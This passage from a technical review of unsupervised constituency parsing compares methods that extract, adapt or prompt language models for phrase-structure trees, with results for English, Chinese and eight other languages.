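The speed of refinement is better evidence that the model already knew some phrase structure. One pass over 7,416 sentences in batches of 32, or about 232 updates, doubled the recall of verb phrases. A model could hardly learn English phrase structure from nothing in so few steps. Refinement more likely strengthened existing distinctions that the tests had measured badly. Those distinctions may not all come from the original pretraining, though, because the grammaticality model had already been trained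 on five million additional sentences.

An adapted parser's score doesn't show how much pretraining contributed, because a parser can score as well without pretraining. The Holographic Neural PCFG of Yamaki and colleagues does so, scoring slightly higher than all three adapted parsers after learning from roughly the same text as the hashing parser. The frozen model's score of about 50 is therefore a safer estimate of the pretrained model's contribution, and the additional 12 points have mixed origins.

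Two further experiments, which none of the three papers reports, would help to separate the sources. The first would repeat the whole adaptation, including the tests or codes, on a transformer with random parameters. The gap between that score and the published one would measure how much pretraining contributes. The second would freeze RoBERTa and train only the added layer, which for the binary codes has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with RoBERTa's 125 million. If the model kept most of its score, the information must already have been in the hidden states.

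Parsers with equal scores can also produce different trees. Shayegh and colleagues compared three parsers that each scored about 60 against the gold trees and found that their agreement with one another was only 56 to 64 F1, while separate runs of DIORA agreed at about 74. They also merged the trees of seven parsers by choosing, for each sentence, the tree that contains the most of the parsers' spans. This raised the score to 70.4, evidently because each parser had found constituents that others missed.

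Kemal and Lieck observed something similar inside their models. On their artificial grammar, the models that learned the structure on their own also grouped words by grammatical category. A new model trained on the resulting trees parsed just as accurately without grouping words this way, so a parser trained on another parser's trees can match its output without learning the same things.

### Work since 2024

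Recent research has mostly moved away from adapting a pretrained model on plain text. In July 2026, Yamaki and colleagues reviewed parsers that use pretrained models. Their examples were still the constituency tests of 2020 and the contextual distortion of 2023, along with methods based on paraphrases from large language models, such as *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025). Two related lines of work address different questions. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) concerns models that learn to build trees during their original training. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) adapts BERT by comparing spans, but the trees come from a large language model and the final stage uses gold trees.

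No published study appears to have repeated any of the three adaptations with a GPT-type model from 2024 or later. The constituency tests would be the easiest to transfer because they contain no masks, and the grammaticality model only has to classify complete sentences, which an autoregressive model can do after reading the last word. The other two adaptations would need more changes because the outside classifier relies on a mask symbol and the binary codes rely on hidden states that reflect context from both sides.

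## Using text written by large language models

Most of the methods so far need a model's attention weights, hidden states or parameters, which the companies behind the largest models do not release. But anyone can read the text those models write, and researchers have used it in two ways. They ask a model to rewrite a sentence and look for the word groups that stay intact, or they ask it to write the tree directly.

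### Word groups that survive rewriting

The cleft sentence "it was a film that they watched" describes the same event and participants as "they watched a film". Linguists call this shared content the predicate-argument structure, which consists of the predicate (watching), its arguments (the people and the film) and the role of each argument. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences* tests the hypothesis that constituents recur more often than other spans across sentences with the same predicate-argument structure, because each constituent expresses one piece of the meaning.

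The parser, span-overlap, gets its sentences from GPT-3.5. Each prompt names a grammatical operation, as in "Generate diverse sentences by passivizing the below sentence." There are six types of operation: moving a phrase, forming a question, changing the tense, forming a passive, forming a cleft sentence, and operations specific to certain languages. The program then strips word endings, so that "watch" matches "watched", and counts exact matches. If $S$ is the set of rewritten sentences, the score of the span from word $i$ to word $j$ is the share of them that contain it:

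$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{\lvert\{s \in S : w_i \ldots w_j \text{ occurs in } s\}\rvert}{\lvert S \rvert}$$

A chart parser finds the binary tree with the highest total score. Suppose that the model rewrites "they watched a film this afternoon" in four ways:

- this afternoon they watched a film
- they will watch a film this afternoon
- it was they who watched a film this afternoon
- a film was watched by them this afternoon

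"A film" and "this afternoon" occur in all four sentences and score 1. "They watched" occurs only in the first and scores 0.25. The best tree contains both noun phrases, along with "watched a film" (0.75) and "watched a film this afternoon" (0.5), for a total of 3.25. No other binary tree scores more than 3.

Span-overlap scored 52.9 on the Penn test set, about four points above contextual distortion but five below the best grammar in the comparison. It did better in other languages, beating every earlier parser tested in eight of ten. The number of sentences it needs does not grow with the number of spans, so it parsed the Penn development set in 14 minutes, compared with about an hour for contextual distortion.

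Movement is the most useful operation. On the English development set, it scored 53.1 alone, and adding the other operations raised the score only to 54.0. Tense changes alone scored 42.9, presumably because they leave most of the word order intact and so preserve constituents and other spans equally well.

The quality of the rewritten sentences also limits the parser. The researchers checked 100 English and Chinese examples. Most kept the original meaning, but GPT-3.5 turned the two-word fragment "Idle Thought" into a sentence about a child lost in a park. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4 gave significantly better trees.

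Noun and prepositional phrases scored higher than verb phrases and clauses of the same length in all ten languages. Verb phrases are also hard to extract from frozen models, but the reason is clearer here. Passives, questions and movement break up a verb phrase while leaving the noun phrases inside it whole.

### Measuring the information in a span

Simple counting can raise a span's score just because the span sits inside a longer one. In the example, "film this" scores 0.5 only because two of the sentences keep "watched a film this afternoon" whole. The same four researchers corrected this a year later in SemInfo (semantic information), which also weights each span by its rarity. Chen and colleagues then used it to train grammars.

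The "bag of substrings" method adapts a standard technique for finding a document's keywords. That technique represents the document's topic as a "bag of words", ignoring word order, and treats a word as a keyword if it is frequent in that document but rare in others. Similarly, the bag of substrings represents a sentence's meaning by the word strings that remain when a model rewrites it. To avoid counting fragments such as "film this", the method counts only maximal substrings, which are strings shared by the original and rewritten sentences that are not part of a longer shared string.

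The probability-weighted information of a substring $s$ about the meaning $m$ of a sentence is

$$I(s,m) = P(s \mid m)\,\log\frac{P(m \mid s)}{P(m)} \;\approx\; F(s)\,\log\frac{N}{n(s)}$$

The first factor is the probability that someone expressing this meaning would use the string. Chen and colleagues estimate it by $F(s)$, the frequency of $s$ as a maximal substring among the rewritten sentences. The second factor measures how strongly the string indicates this meaning rather than another. They estimate it from $N$, the number of sentences in the corpus, and $n(s)$, the number of those that share $s$ with the original as a maximal substring.

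The table applies the formula to the four rewritten sentences, with invented counts for a corpus of 40,000 sentences. It leaves out a logarithmic adjustment that Chen and colleagues make to the frequencies.

| Span | Overlap score | Frequency as maximal substring | Corpus sentences sharing it | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a film | 1.00 | 0.25 | 40 | 1.7 |
| this afternoon | 1.00 | 0.50 | 400 | 2.3 |
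| watched a film this afternoon | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 | 4.6 |
| they watched a film | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.3 |
| watched a film | 0.75 | 0 | – | 0 |
| film this | 0.50 | 0 | – | 0 |

The SemInfo of a tree is the sum of its spans' scores. A tree with the verb phrase and both noun phrases scores 8.6, while the best tree with "they watched a film" scores 6.3. The verb phrase now scores higher than either noun phrase because so few other sentences contain it. SemInfo does not distinguish between "watched a film" and "a film this afternoon" because both score zero, and the Penn annotators bracketed neither.

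### Training a grammar on SemInfo

A PCFG normally learns by making the training sentences as probable as possible. Chen and colleagues add a second goal, which is to prefer trees with high SemInfo. From the grammar's own rule probabilities they compute how likely each span is to be a constituent, and these probabilities define a distribution $q$ over trees. They sample trees from it and maximize

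$$\log p(x) + \mathbb{E}_{t \sim q}\Big[\big(I(t) - \bar I\,\big)\log q(t \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the sentence, $I(t)$ is the SemInfo of tree $t$, and $\bar I$ is the average SemInfo of the sampled trees. The first term keeps likelihood in the objective, which Chen and colleagues found made training much more stable. Training makes trees with above-average SemInfo more probable and those with below-average SemInfo less probable. A further term, omitted here, discourages the grammar from settling on one tree too early.

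The paraphrases came from GPT-4o-mini and cost about $5 on average. The table compares ordinary training with SemInfo training for five kinds of PCFG in English, with results averaged over three runs.

| Grammar | F1, likelihood only | F1, with SemInfo | Verb phrases found, likelihood only | Verb phrases found, with SemInfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | 51.0 | 64.5 | 28% | 66% |
| Compound PCFG | 53.8 | 65.7 | 41% | 71% |
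| TN-PCFG | 53.4 | 66.6 | 46% | 72% |
| Simple Neural PCFG | 58.2 | 67.2 | 80% | 76% |
| Simple Compound PCFG | 49.4 | 67.3 | 29% | 74% |

The gain averages 13.1 points in English and 7.85 points across all five grammars and four languages (English, Chinese, French and German). Much of the English gain comes from verb phrases and subordinate clauses, possibly in part because of the weight SemInfo gives to long, rare strings. Yamaki and colleagues also got their best English score with SemInfo, a paraphrase-based objective.

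Chen and colleagues also tested whether likelihood and SemInfo can be used to distinguish good trees from bad ones. They trained eight copies of each grammar on likelihood alone, starting from different random seeds, and compared the copies' trees for each sentence. The rank correlation between SemInfo and F1 averaged between 0.63 and 0.93, depending on the grammar. For likelihood it was between −0.01 and 0.11, so a copy that assigned a sentence a higher probability was hardly more likely to parse it well.

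Over the whole validation set, likelihood ranked copies of the neural PCFG well by tree quality early in training, but the correlation later fell below 0.4. Later improvements in prediction evidently come from something other than better trees, which fits the earlier observation that grammars with nearly equal likelihood can produce different trees.

The grammar also corrects errors in the paraphrases. Choosing the tree with the highest SemInfo, without any grammar, scored 58.3. When the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 wrote the paraphrases, that score fell to 43.3, but a neural PCFG trained on them still reached 59.0, eight points more than with likelihood alone. The grammars themselves may limit further gains, since two of them scored only 69 to 75 when trained directly on gold trees.

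Chen and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that constituents carry the meaning of a sentence, but their prompts weaken that conclusion. The prompts request clefts, topicalization (moving a phrase to the front) and "heavy NP shift" (moving a long noun phrase to the end), and some request questions whose answers are substrings of the sentence. Linguists use these as constituency tests, and here the language model applies them to phrases it selects. The surviving strings therefore reflect the model's ability to perform grammatical operations as well as its ability to interpret meaning. Asking the model only to say the same thing in other words would help separate the two.

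### Asking for the tree

Asking a model for a bracketed tree is simpler but has often worked less well. GPT-4o-mini scored 36.2 in English when Chen and colleagues asked it for trees, 22 points lower than the trees computed from its paraphrases. GPT-3.5 also scored 36.2 in the span-overlap study. Both scores are lower than those of right-branching trees.

*Constituency Parsing using LLMs* reports much higher scores for some models. Its prompt explains the task and the labels, and the five-shot version adds five example trees. The paper uses labelled evalb scores, and it evaluates GPT-4 on a sample of 500 test sentences.

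| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 55.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |

GPT-3.5 scores 19 points higher here than in the span-overlap study, even though the labels must also be correct. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. This study also replaced punctuation marks with special symbols, because punctuation often led to broken trees.

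The score of 76.87 mentioned earlier comes from GPT-4 with two model agents that check each tree for errors and send it back for revision. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* reports it as the best result for unsupervised parsing, ahead of the constituency tests of Cao, Kitaev and Klein. However, the scoring rules differ, and a prompted model can produce flat phrases, which a binary parser cannot.

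Many errors concern the form of the tree. Of the trees Qwen 2.5 72B wrote for Penn sentences, 42 percent were invalid without examples and 30 percent with five examples. Typical faults are unmatched brackets, labels with no word, and several words under one label, as in "(VBD had been putting)". Models also alter the sentence by repeating part of it, continuing it, or changing a word, for example from "84" to "81".

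Whether invalid trees are counted can determine the result. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* gave GPT-4 ten example trees and tested it on dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews. GPT-4 scored 78.7 on its valid trees alone but 29.3 when invalid trees were counted. In *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, it scored 65.2 on the same five kinds of text, with invalid output counted. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) warns that models usually produce valid trees only for simpler sentences, so a weak model may score well if only its few valid trees are counted.

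Other errors are structural. Tian, Xia and Song (2024) found in *Large Language Models Are No Longer Shallow Parsers* that models have trouble with deeply nested trees, and they divided the task into three steps. With five examples, GPT-4 then scored 79.3, not counting invalid trees. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* repeated the experiment and found that about 15 percent of the trees were invalid, and that counting them lowered the score from 80.0 to 75.9. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute parsing errors to models not fully using the grammar rules in treebanks.

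A model may still be able to analyze a sentence better than its written tree suggests. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o was asked to link every word to the word it depends on and got only 12 percent of the links right, compared with 91 percent for a conventional parser. But when asked about one ambiguous prepositional phrase at a time, GPT-4 chose the right attachment in 95 percent of cases. That test had only 20 sentences, but it suggests that writing out the whole structure is a large part of the difficulty.

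No published study appears to have scored bracketed trees from the leading models of late 2026 on the Penn Treebank. Those models are far more capable than GPT-4 and probably now rarely make errors such as unmatched brackets. The scores above are best read as results for models from 2023 and 2024.

### What the model may have read

Trees obtained by prompting a model are weak evidence that it learned syntax from ordinary text, because it has probably also read about syntax. Textbooks and lecture notes describe phrases and show how to bracket them. The full Penn Treebank requires a licence, but NLTK, a free programming toolkit, distributes nearly 4,000 of its trees. Research papers also print trees; for example, *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* gives the complete gold trees of two sentences.

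Some prompts rely on this exposure. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) tells the model to follow the Penn Treebank guidelines without including them, so apart from what a few example trees show, the model must have already learned the conventions. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* assumes that trees are rare in training text, but five example trees raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and GPT-3.5's by 11. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 had already learned the format and many of the conventions, though the label descriptions in the prompt may have helped.

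Testing on other kinds of text partly checks for memorization, since a model that had memorized Penn trees should do worse elsewhere. Without examples, GPT-4 fell from 73.0 on Penn to an average of 64.2 on the five other kinds of text. But a supervised parser trained on Penn fell by about as much, from 95.7 to 87.2, and Llama 3 70B rose from 45.0 to 47.5. GPT-4's drop could come from memorized trees or from less familiar text.

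Testing a model on sentences that annotators bracket after its training ends would rule out memorized trees. *AfriSUD* (2026) provides newly annotated sentences in African languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Xhosa, but its trees link individual words and have no phrases. Its prompts include a numbered list of words and specify a fixed data format, which makes dropped or changed words easier to detect. A constituency version could also use new bracketing conventions, so that no published tree would show the right answer.

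A model tested on new sentences can still use what it learned about syntax from textbooks, so a second kind of control avoids asking about syntax. The word-deletion task in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* does this, and most of its correct answers are ungrammatical fragments that a model is unlikely to have read. Many of the test sentences come from the Penn and Chinese Treebanks, but the researchers also wrote new ones. ChatGPT deleted a constituent in 87 percent of the English trials that used the new sentences.

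The most direct control would be to train two models on the same text, except with linguistics texts and bracketed sentences removed for one of them, and give both the same prompts. Small models would make this practical, but the smallest ones in the table above could hardly write a valid tree, so the comparison might have to use paraphrases or deleted words instead of trees. For existing models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, researchers could at least search that data for the test sentences and their trees.

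## Results for Chinese and other languages

The right-branching baseline scores much lower in Chinese (20.0) than in English (39.5), and lower still in Hungarian (12.7), so a good score in Chinese or Hungarian is more convincing than one in English. Researchers have tested frozen models on Hungarian and seven other languages, but apparently not on the Chinese Treebank. The published Chinese results come from learned grammars, adapted models and text written by large language models.

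### Why Chinese is a harder test

The sentence 我看了他们喜欢的电影 means "I watched the film they like". In the style of the Chinese Treebank, its tree is:

```
IP
├── 我  (I)
└── VP
    ├── 看  (watch)
    ├── 了  (completed action)
    └── NP
        ├── CP
        │   ├── IP  他们 喜欢  (they like)
        │   └── 的  (links the clause to the noun)
        └── 电影  (film)
```

IP marks a clause, and CP marks a clause with a linking word such as 的. The verb comes before its object, as in English, but the noun 电影 ("film") comes last in its phrase, after the relative clause.

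The right-branching tree contains two of the four gold spans, the verb phrase and the noun phrase, for an F1 of 0.444. It misses the spans inside the relative clause because none of them runs to the end of the sentence. For the English translation, it contains three of the four gold spans, including "they like", for an F1 of 0.75. The left-branching tree contains none of the Chinese gold spans. Neither fixed rule matches Chinese well because its phrases branch in both directions.

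The annotation rules differ too. Unlike the Penn Treebank, the Chinese Treebank separates arguments from adjuncts. A parser that groups the verb with its object before adding "yesterday" therefore gets credit for both groups in Chinese but loses points for the smaller one in English. As a result, a method tuned on the Penn Treebank may suit Chinese trees less well.

Parsers trained on gold trees also do worse in Chinese than in English, so some of the gap between the two languages is not due to learning from plain text. *Straight to the Tree* (2018), which learns syntactic distances from a treebank, reached 86.5 in Chinese, a record at the time for a single model. The later BERT-based parser scored four points lower in Chinese than in English.

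### From characters to words

The annotators' rules divide the example's ten characters into seven words, but Chinese BERT treats each character as a separate token.

| Characters | 我 | 看 | 了 | 他 们 | 喜 欢 | 的 | 电 影 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9–10 |
| Treebank word | I | watch | (completed) | they | like | (link) | film |

An extraction method has to reduce a ten-by-ten grid of attention weights between characters to a seven-by-seven grid between words. Zeng and Xiong's rule for subwords adds up the weights from each character to the characters of another word, then averages these sums over the characters of the first word. For example, if the weights from 喜 to 电 and 影 are 0.1 and 0.2, and those from 欢 are 0.2 and 0.3, the sums are 0.3 and 0.5, so the weight from 喜欢 ("like") to 电影 ("film") is 0.4.

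*Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021), which studied English, averages in both directions, and this would give 0.2. Averaging affects only the rarer English words that BERT splits, but in Chinese it would halve the weight on every two-character word. Single-character grammatical particles such as 了 and 的 would keep their full weight and so count for more than most nouns and verbs.

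Contextual distortion replaces a span with a single mask. In English that mask can stand for any common word, but in Chinese BERT it stands for one character, so the model could not fill it with a two-character word like 电影 ("film").

A parser can also build its tree over characters and convert the spans to words afterwards. Yamaki and colleagues did this in Japanese, which is also written without spaces, and kept only the spans that began and ended at the boundaries of morphemes, the units into which the Japanese treebank divides its text. In the Chinese example, 他们喜欢 would become the two-word span "they like", but 们喜欢 would drop out because it starts in the middle of "they". The Holographic PCFG scored 58.9 on Japanese characters and 59.5 on morphemes. The Simple Neural PCFG fell from 58.1 to 44.7, with a standard deviation of almost 16 between runs. Nobody appears to have repeated the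 experiment in Chinese.

Most researchers avoid the problem by giving the parser sentences that annotators have already split into words. *Dependency Language Models for Transition-based Dependency Parsing* (2016) uses gold segmentation on Chinese test sentences to match earlier work, and papers on unsupervised parsing also treat the words as given. This segmentation is a form of human annotation, and it helps the parser by reducing the number of possible trees. A ten-character sentence has 4,862 possible binary trees over its characters, but only 132 if those characters are grouped into seven words.

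### Scores on the Chinese Treebank

The table gives unlabelled sentence F1 without punctuation. All the papers that name the treebank version use 5.1. Wang and Utiyama collected several of the earlier scores.

| Parser | Year | Language model used | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound PCFG | 2019 | None | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| TN-PCFG | 2021 | None | 39.2 | – |
| Co-training | 2021 | Adapted transformer | 41.8 | 43.3 |
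| Rank-PCFG | 2022 | None | 32.4 | – |
| Simple Compound PCFG | 2023 | None | 42.9 | – |
| Span-overlap | 2024 | GPT-3.5, for rewriting | 48.7 | – |
| Binary codes (hashing) | 2024 | Adapted Chinese RoBERTa | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Neural PCFG with SemInfo | 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, for paraphrases | 53.9 | – |
| Holographic PCFG | 2026 | None | 51.8 | – |
| Extraction from a frozen model | – | – | None found | – |

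The averages cover three runs for SemInfo, four for the binary codes and five for the Holographic PCFG.

A method's success in English does not reliably predict its success in Chinese. Rank-PCFG scores 64.1 on Penn, nearly nine points above the compound PCFG, but scores almost four points below the compound PCFG in Chinese. Kim, Dyer and Rush reused their English settings for Chinese to avoid fitting the method too closely to Penn. Yamaki and colleagues also kept their English settings and still scored 51.8 in Chinese.

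The table makes progress since 2019 look larger than it was. When Chen and colleagues trained the compound PCFG themselves, without SemInfo, it scored 51.5 in Chinese instead of 36.0, and the neural PCFG scored 42.1 instead of 25.7. Adding SemInfo raised the neural PCFG's score by 11 points but lowered the compound PCFG's by one. Chen and colleagues also report an 11-point lead over the next best Chinese result, but their own table includes span-overlap's score of 48.7, which makes the lead about five points.

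They used twice as many phrase symbols as Kim, Dyer and Rush, which may explain part of the difference. But in English their compound PCFG scored only slightly lower than the original, so something specific to the Chinese data is a more likely cause. Researchers divide the treebank in two ways. *Straight to the Tree* tests on articles 271 to 300, the usual choice for constituency parsing. *Dependency Language Models for Transition-based Dependency Parsing* tests on articles 816 to 885 and 1137 to 1147. Kim, Dyer and Rush took their division from a paper on dependency parsing, while Chen and colleagues say only that they used the official one. Some rows of the table may therefore report scores on different test sentences.

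Yamaki and colleagues probably used the smaller test set, since theirs has 5,406 gold constituents, compared with 35,120 in the English test set. With so few constituents, a difference of a point or two between parsers is weak evidence that one is better.

Comparisons within a single paper are safer. The Holographic PCFG beats the Simple Neural PCFG by 11.2 points in Chinese and finds more constituents of every length and of every common type except quantity phrases. Its recall of verb phrases is 56 percent in both Chinese and English, but its recall of noun phrases is 67 percent in Chinese and 84 percent in English. Long modifiers before the noun, as in Chinese, would be expected to make noun phrases harder to find.

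The binary codes of Wang and Utiyama come closest to testing what syntax a Chinese language model has learned, although training changes the model. The codes needed 36 to 44 bits in Chinese, compared with 16 to 24 in English, and Wang and Utiyama suspect the small Chinese training set is why. Their eight combinations of model and code length averaged between 41.2 and 48.5, but the best run of each scored between 49.0 and 50.3, so the settings seem to differ mainly in how often training goes wrong. The Chinese RoBERTa also had some help with word boundaries, because its developers used an automatic segmenter to mask whole words.

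*Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* treats Chinese as right-branching, like English. In Chinese, the inside classifier scored 37.8 when trained only on seed examples. Self-training and co-training added four points, compared with seven in English. In Japanese, with the seed rule reversed, the full method scored 39.2 by evalb, ten points above left-branching trees. The paper leaves the constituency-test parser of Cao, Kitaev and Klein out of these comparisons because someone with linguistic expertise would have to design new tests for each language.

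Asking GPT-4o-mini for the tree gave the worst results. It scored 11.8 in Chinese, lower than random trees, but between 30 and 36 in English, French and German. The model may have had trouble keeping to the treebank's word boundaries, though Chen and colleagues do not analyse its errors.

### Eight more languages

Research on extracting trees in other languages began with translation models. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the trees Mareček and Rosa extracted from these models' attention scored up to 32.8 in English, 43.6 in German and 44.2 in French.

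The usual test for general language models is a collection of treebanks from a 2013 competition on the Statistical Parsing of Morphologically Rich Languages (SPMRL), which are languages whose words change form a great deal. Li and Lu applied contextual distortion to eight of these languages, and Kim, Li and Lee applied their chart method with the 20 or so best attention heads. Both results in the table use multilingual BERT, a single frozen model trained on about a hundred languages. The baselines, ceilings and scores in the last column come from Yamaki and colleagues.

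| Language | Right-branching | Best binary trees | Compound PCFG | Chart method | Contextual distortion | Holographic PCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 15.4 | 63.2 | 27.9 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 33.7 |
| French | 26.4 | 72.1 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 | 50.9 |
| German | 14.7 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| Hebrew | 30.0 | 81.1 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 50.4 | 45.6 |
| Hungarian | 12.7 | 58.7 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
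| Korean | 19.2 | 91.1 | 27.7 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 37.3 |
| Polish | 34.2 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 42.9 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| Swedish | 30.4 | 64.4 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 44.6 |
| Average | 22.9 | 68.9 | 33.4 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 44.0 |

Contextual distortion scores higher than the chart method in six languages and lower in Hungarian and Korean. The compound PCFG scores lower than both frozen methods in every language.

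The first column is the most relevant to whether the models encode syntax. In English, contextual distortion with BERT-base beats right-branching trees by only nine points. In these languages, it beats the better of right-branching and left-branching trees by 16 to 26 points. A preference for branching in one direction cannot explain these margins, so these results are stronger evidence than the English ones that frozen models contain information about phrases.

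The raw scores understate how well the method performs because the maximum possible scores are low. Gold trees in German and Hungarian are so flat that no binary parser can reach a score of 60. On average, contextual distortion achieves 66 percent of the maximum possible score in the eight languages and 58 percent in English.

The weakness with verb phrases also appears in languages other than English. Kim, Li and Lee measured recall in the languages whose treebanks label both noun phrases and verb phrases. Their method found more than half of the noun phrases in each language, but a much smaller share of the verb phrases.

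The compound PCFG's average of 33.4 makes the frozen models look stronger than they are. The study that reported it chose the grammar's settings on English trees, while both frozen methods used gold trees from each language to choose heads or layers. Kim, Li and Lee acknowledge that this may have given their method an unfair advantage. Yamaki and colleagues quote different runs of the same grammar that average 40.2 over these languages, which reduces contextual distortion's lead from 12.4 points to 5.6.

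Frozen multilingual BERT nevertheless scores slightly higher on average than the Holographic PCFG of 2026, which leads by about 15 points in English. One likely reason is that most of the SPMRL treebanks are small, so the grammar has less text to learn from. When trained on 5,000 English sentences instead of about 40,000, the Holographic PCFG scores 49.3, roughly the same as frozen BERT. The grammar's biggest lead over contextual distortion is in German, which has by far the largest SPMRL treebank.

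Some differences between the two frozen methods come from design choices that researchers made on English. Adjusting Li and Lu's distortions for length before adding them, instead of afterwards, raises the German score from 40.8 to 45.8 but hardly changes the average. Squaring the distances helps with all four models on Penn but does not change the average here.

### Tokens and training text

Results in Korean may depend on how the text is split into units. Particles that mark the subject or object attach to the noun, so a single noun appears in many written forms. A grammar that treats each form as a separate word has few examples of most of them, while a language model splits them into subwords and can recognize the parts they share. Kim, Li and Lee suggest that this partly explains why the PCFGs did so badly in Korean and Swedish. No experiment has isolated the effect, which would require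 giving a grammar the same subwords.

Unseen words cause a similar problem in German. Chen and colleagues found that 14 percent of the words in the German evaluation data were missing from the training data, compared with 5 to 7 percent in English, Chinese and French. German was the only one of the four languages in which grammars trained with SemInfo did worse than choosing the tree with the highest SemInfo.

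The choice of language model also matters. Kim, Li and Lee tried XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa trained on far more text. The chart method averages 45.2 with XLM-R, almost as much as contextual distortion with multilingual BERT. In Korean, the chart method scores 54.3 and greedy splitting scores 55.9. A multilingual model also beat the models trained on a single language in all five languages where Kim, Li and Lee could compare them.

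But training on more text in a language does not clearly improve the trees extracted for it. XLM-R learned from 300.8 gigabytes of English and 2.0 of Basque, yet the chart method scores 47.0 in English and 45.1 in Basque, where the ceiling is much lower. (The paper's table swaps the labels for gigabytes and tokens.) Kim, Li and Lee point out that XLM-R's developers sampled rarer languages more often than their share of the text, which would weaken any link between the amount of text and the score. Basque may also have benefited from what the model learned in other languages.

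### Attention heads that transfer from English

Choosing heads separately for each language requires gold trees in that language. Kim, Li and Lee therefore also chose the heads on the English development set alone and used them to parse the other eight languages. The table shows the results for XLM-R.

| Language | Heads chosen on that language | Heads chosen on English |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 45.1 | 43.7 |
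| French | 45.5 | 46.2 |
| German | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| Hebrew | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Hungarian | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Korean | 54.3 | 48.9 |
| Polish | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Swedish | 41.5 | 41.4 |

The average falls by less than a point, and most of the loss is in Korean. Scores rise for Hebrew and Polish, whose development sets have only 500 and 821 sentences. Kim, Li and Lee suggest that small sets make the choice of heads less reliable. Heads chosen on English can therefore be used to parse a language that has no treebank, although this still requires annotated English sentences.

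To see why the heads transfer, Kim, Li and Lee compared the 20 best heads of XLM-R in each of the nine languages, including English. Most were in the upper half of the model and appeared on several languages' lists, and a few appeared on all nine. Kim, Li and Lee call these heads universal and describe them as sensitive to phrase structure regardless of language. The overlap is not an accident, since the chance of even one head appearing on all nine lists would be about three in a million if each list were a random 20 of the model's 144 heads.

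The overlap could also come from heads that attend mainly to nearby tokens, rather than from syntax. Such a head gives neighbouring words similar attention distributions in any language, and short phrases consist of neighbouring words. It might therefore rank among the best 20 in every language, and it would find noun phrases more easily than verb phrases, as the real heads do. Running the same heads on sentences with shuffled words would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a head that responds only to distance should group the shuffled words in much the same way.

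The transfer method could also provide the missing Chinese result. XLM-R's pretraining data includes Chinese text, so attention heads chosen on Penn Treebank sentences could be used to parse the Chinese Treebank without any Chinese trees. Running the parser once with the annotators' word boundaries and once with an automatic segmenter's would show how much the score depends on human segmentation.

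## What agreement with a treebank shows about a model's knowledge

When a frozen model's trees match the gold trees better than random trees do, researchers often conclude that the model encodes constituents. That conclusion holds only if the match comes from pretraining rather than from the network's design or the extraction formula, and if the model learned phrase structure itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. When the trees miss some part of syntax, researchers can conclude that the model lacks it only if the extractor would have found it had the model encoded it, and if the annotators' analysis is the only reasonable one.

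### Untrained models as a control

Kim and colleagues tested the first step by applying their formulas to an XLNet-base with random parameters. They also tried a trained distance in place of the fixed formula. A single linear layer read XLNet's hidden states and predicted the syntactic distance at each gap, learning from the Penn training trees while XLNet itself stayed frozen. For each pair of gaps $i$ and $j$, training minimizes

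$$\Big[\,1-\operatorname{sign}\big(d_i^{\text{gold}}-d_j^{\text{gold}}\big)\big(d_i^{\text{pred}}-d_j^{\text{pred}}\big)\Big]^+$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. In the running example, the gap after "they" should have a larger distance than the gap after "film". If the layer predicts 0.5 and 0.4, the order is right but the penalty is still 0.9. It disappears once the difference reaches 1.

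| XLNet-base | Distance | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses | Adverb phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed formula, attention | 20.1 | 25% | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| Pretrained | Fixed formula, attention | 40.1 | 56% | 26% | 35% | 68% |
| Untrained | Trained on gold trees | 41.2 | 58% | 29% | 28% | 41% |
| Pretrained, worst layer | Trained on gold trees | 58.0 | 75% | 56% | 47% | 61% |
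| Pretrained, best layer | Trained on gold trees | 65.1 | 82% | 67% | 61% | 73% |

With the fixed formula, the untrained network scores two points above random trees, so its design and the formula contribute little. Pretraining accounts for most of the other 20 points. The exact gain is uncertain because the pretrained score of 40.1 is the best of many settings, while the untrained score of 20.1 is an average.

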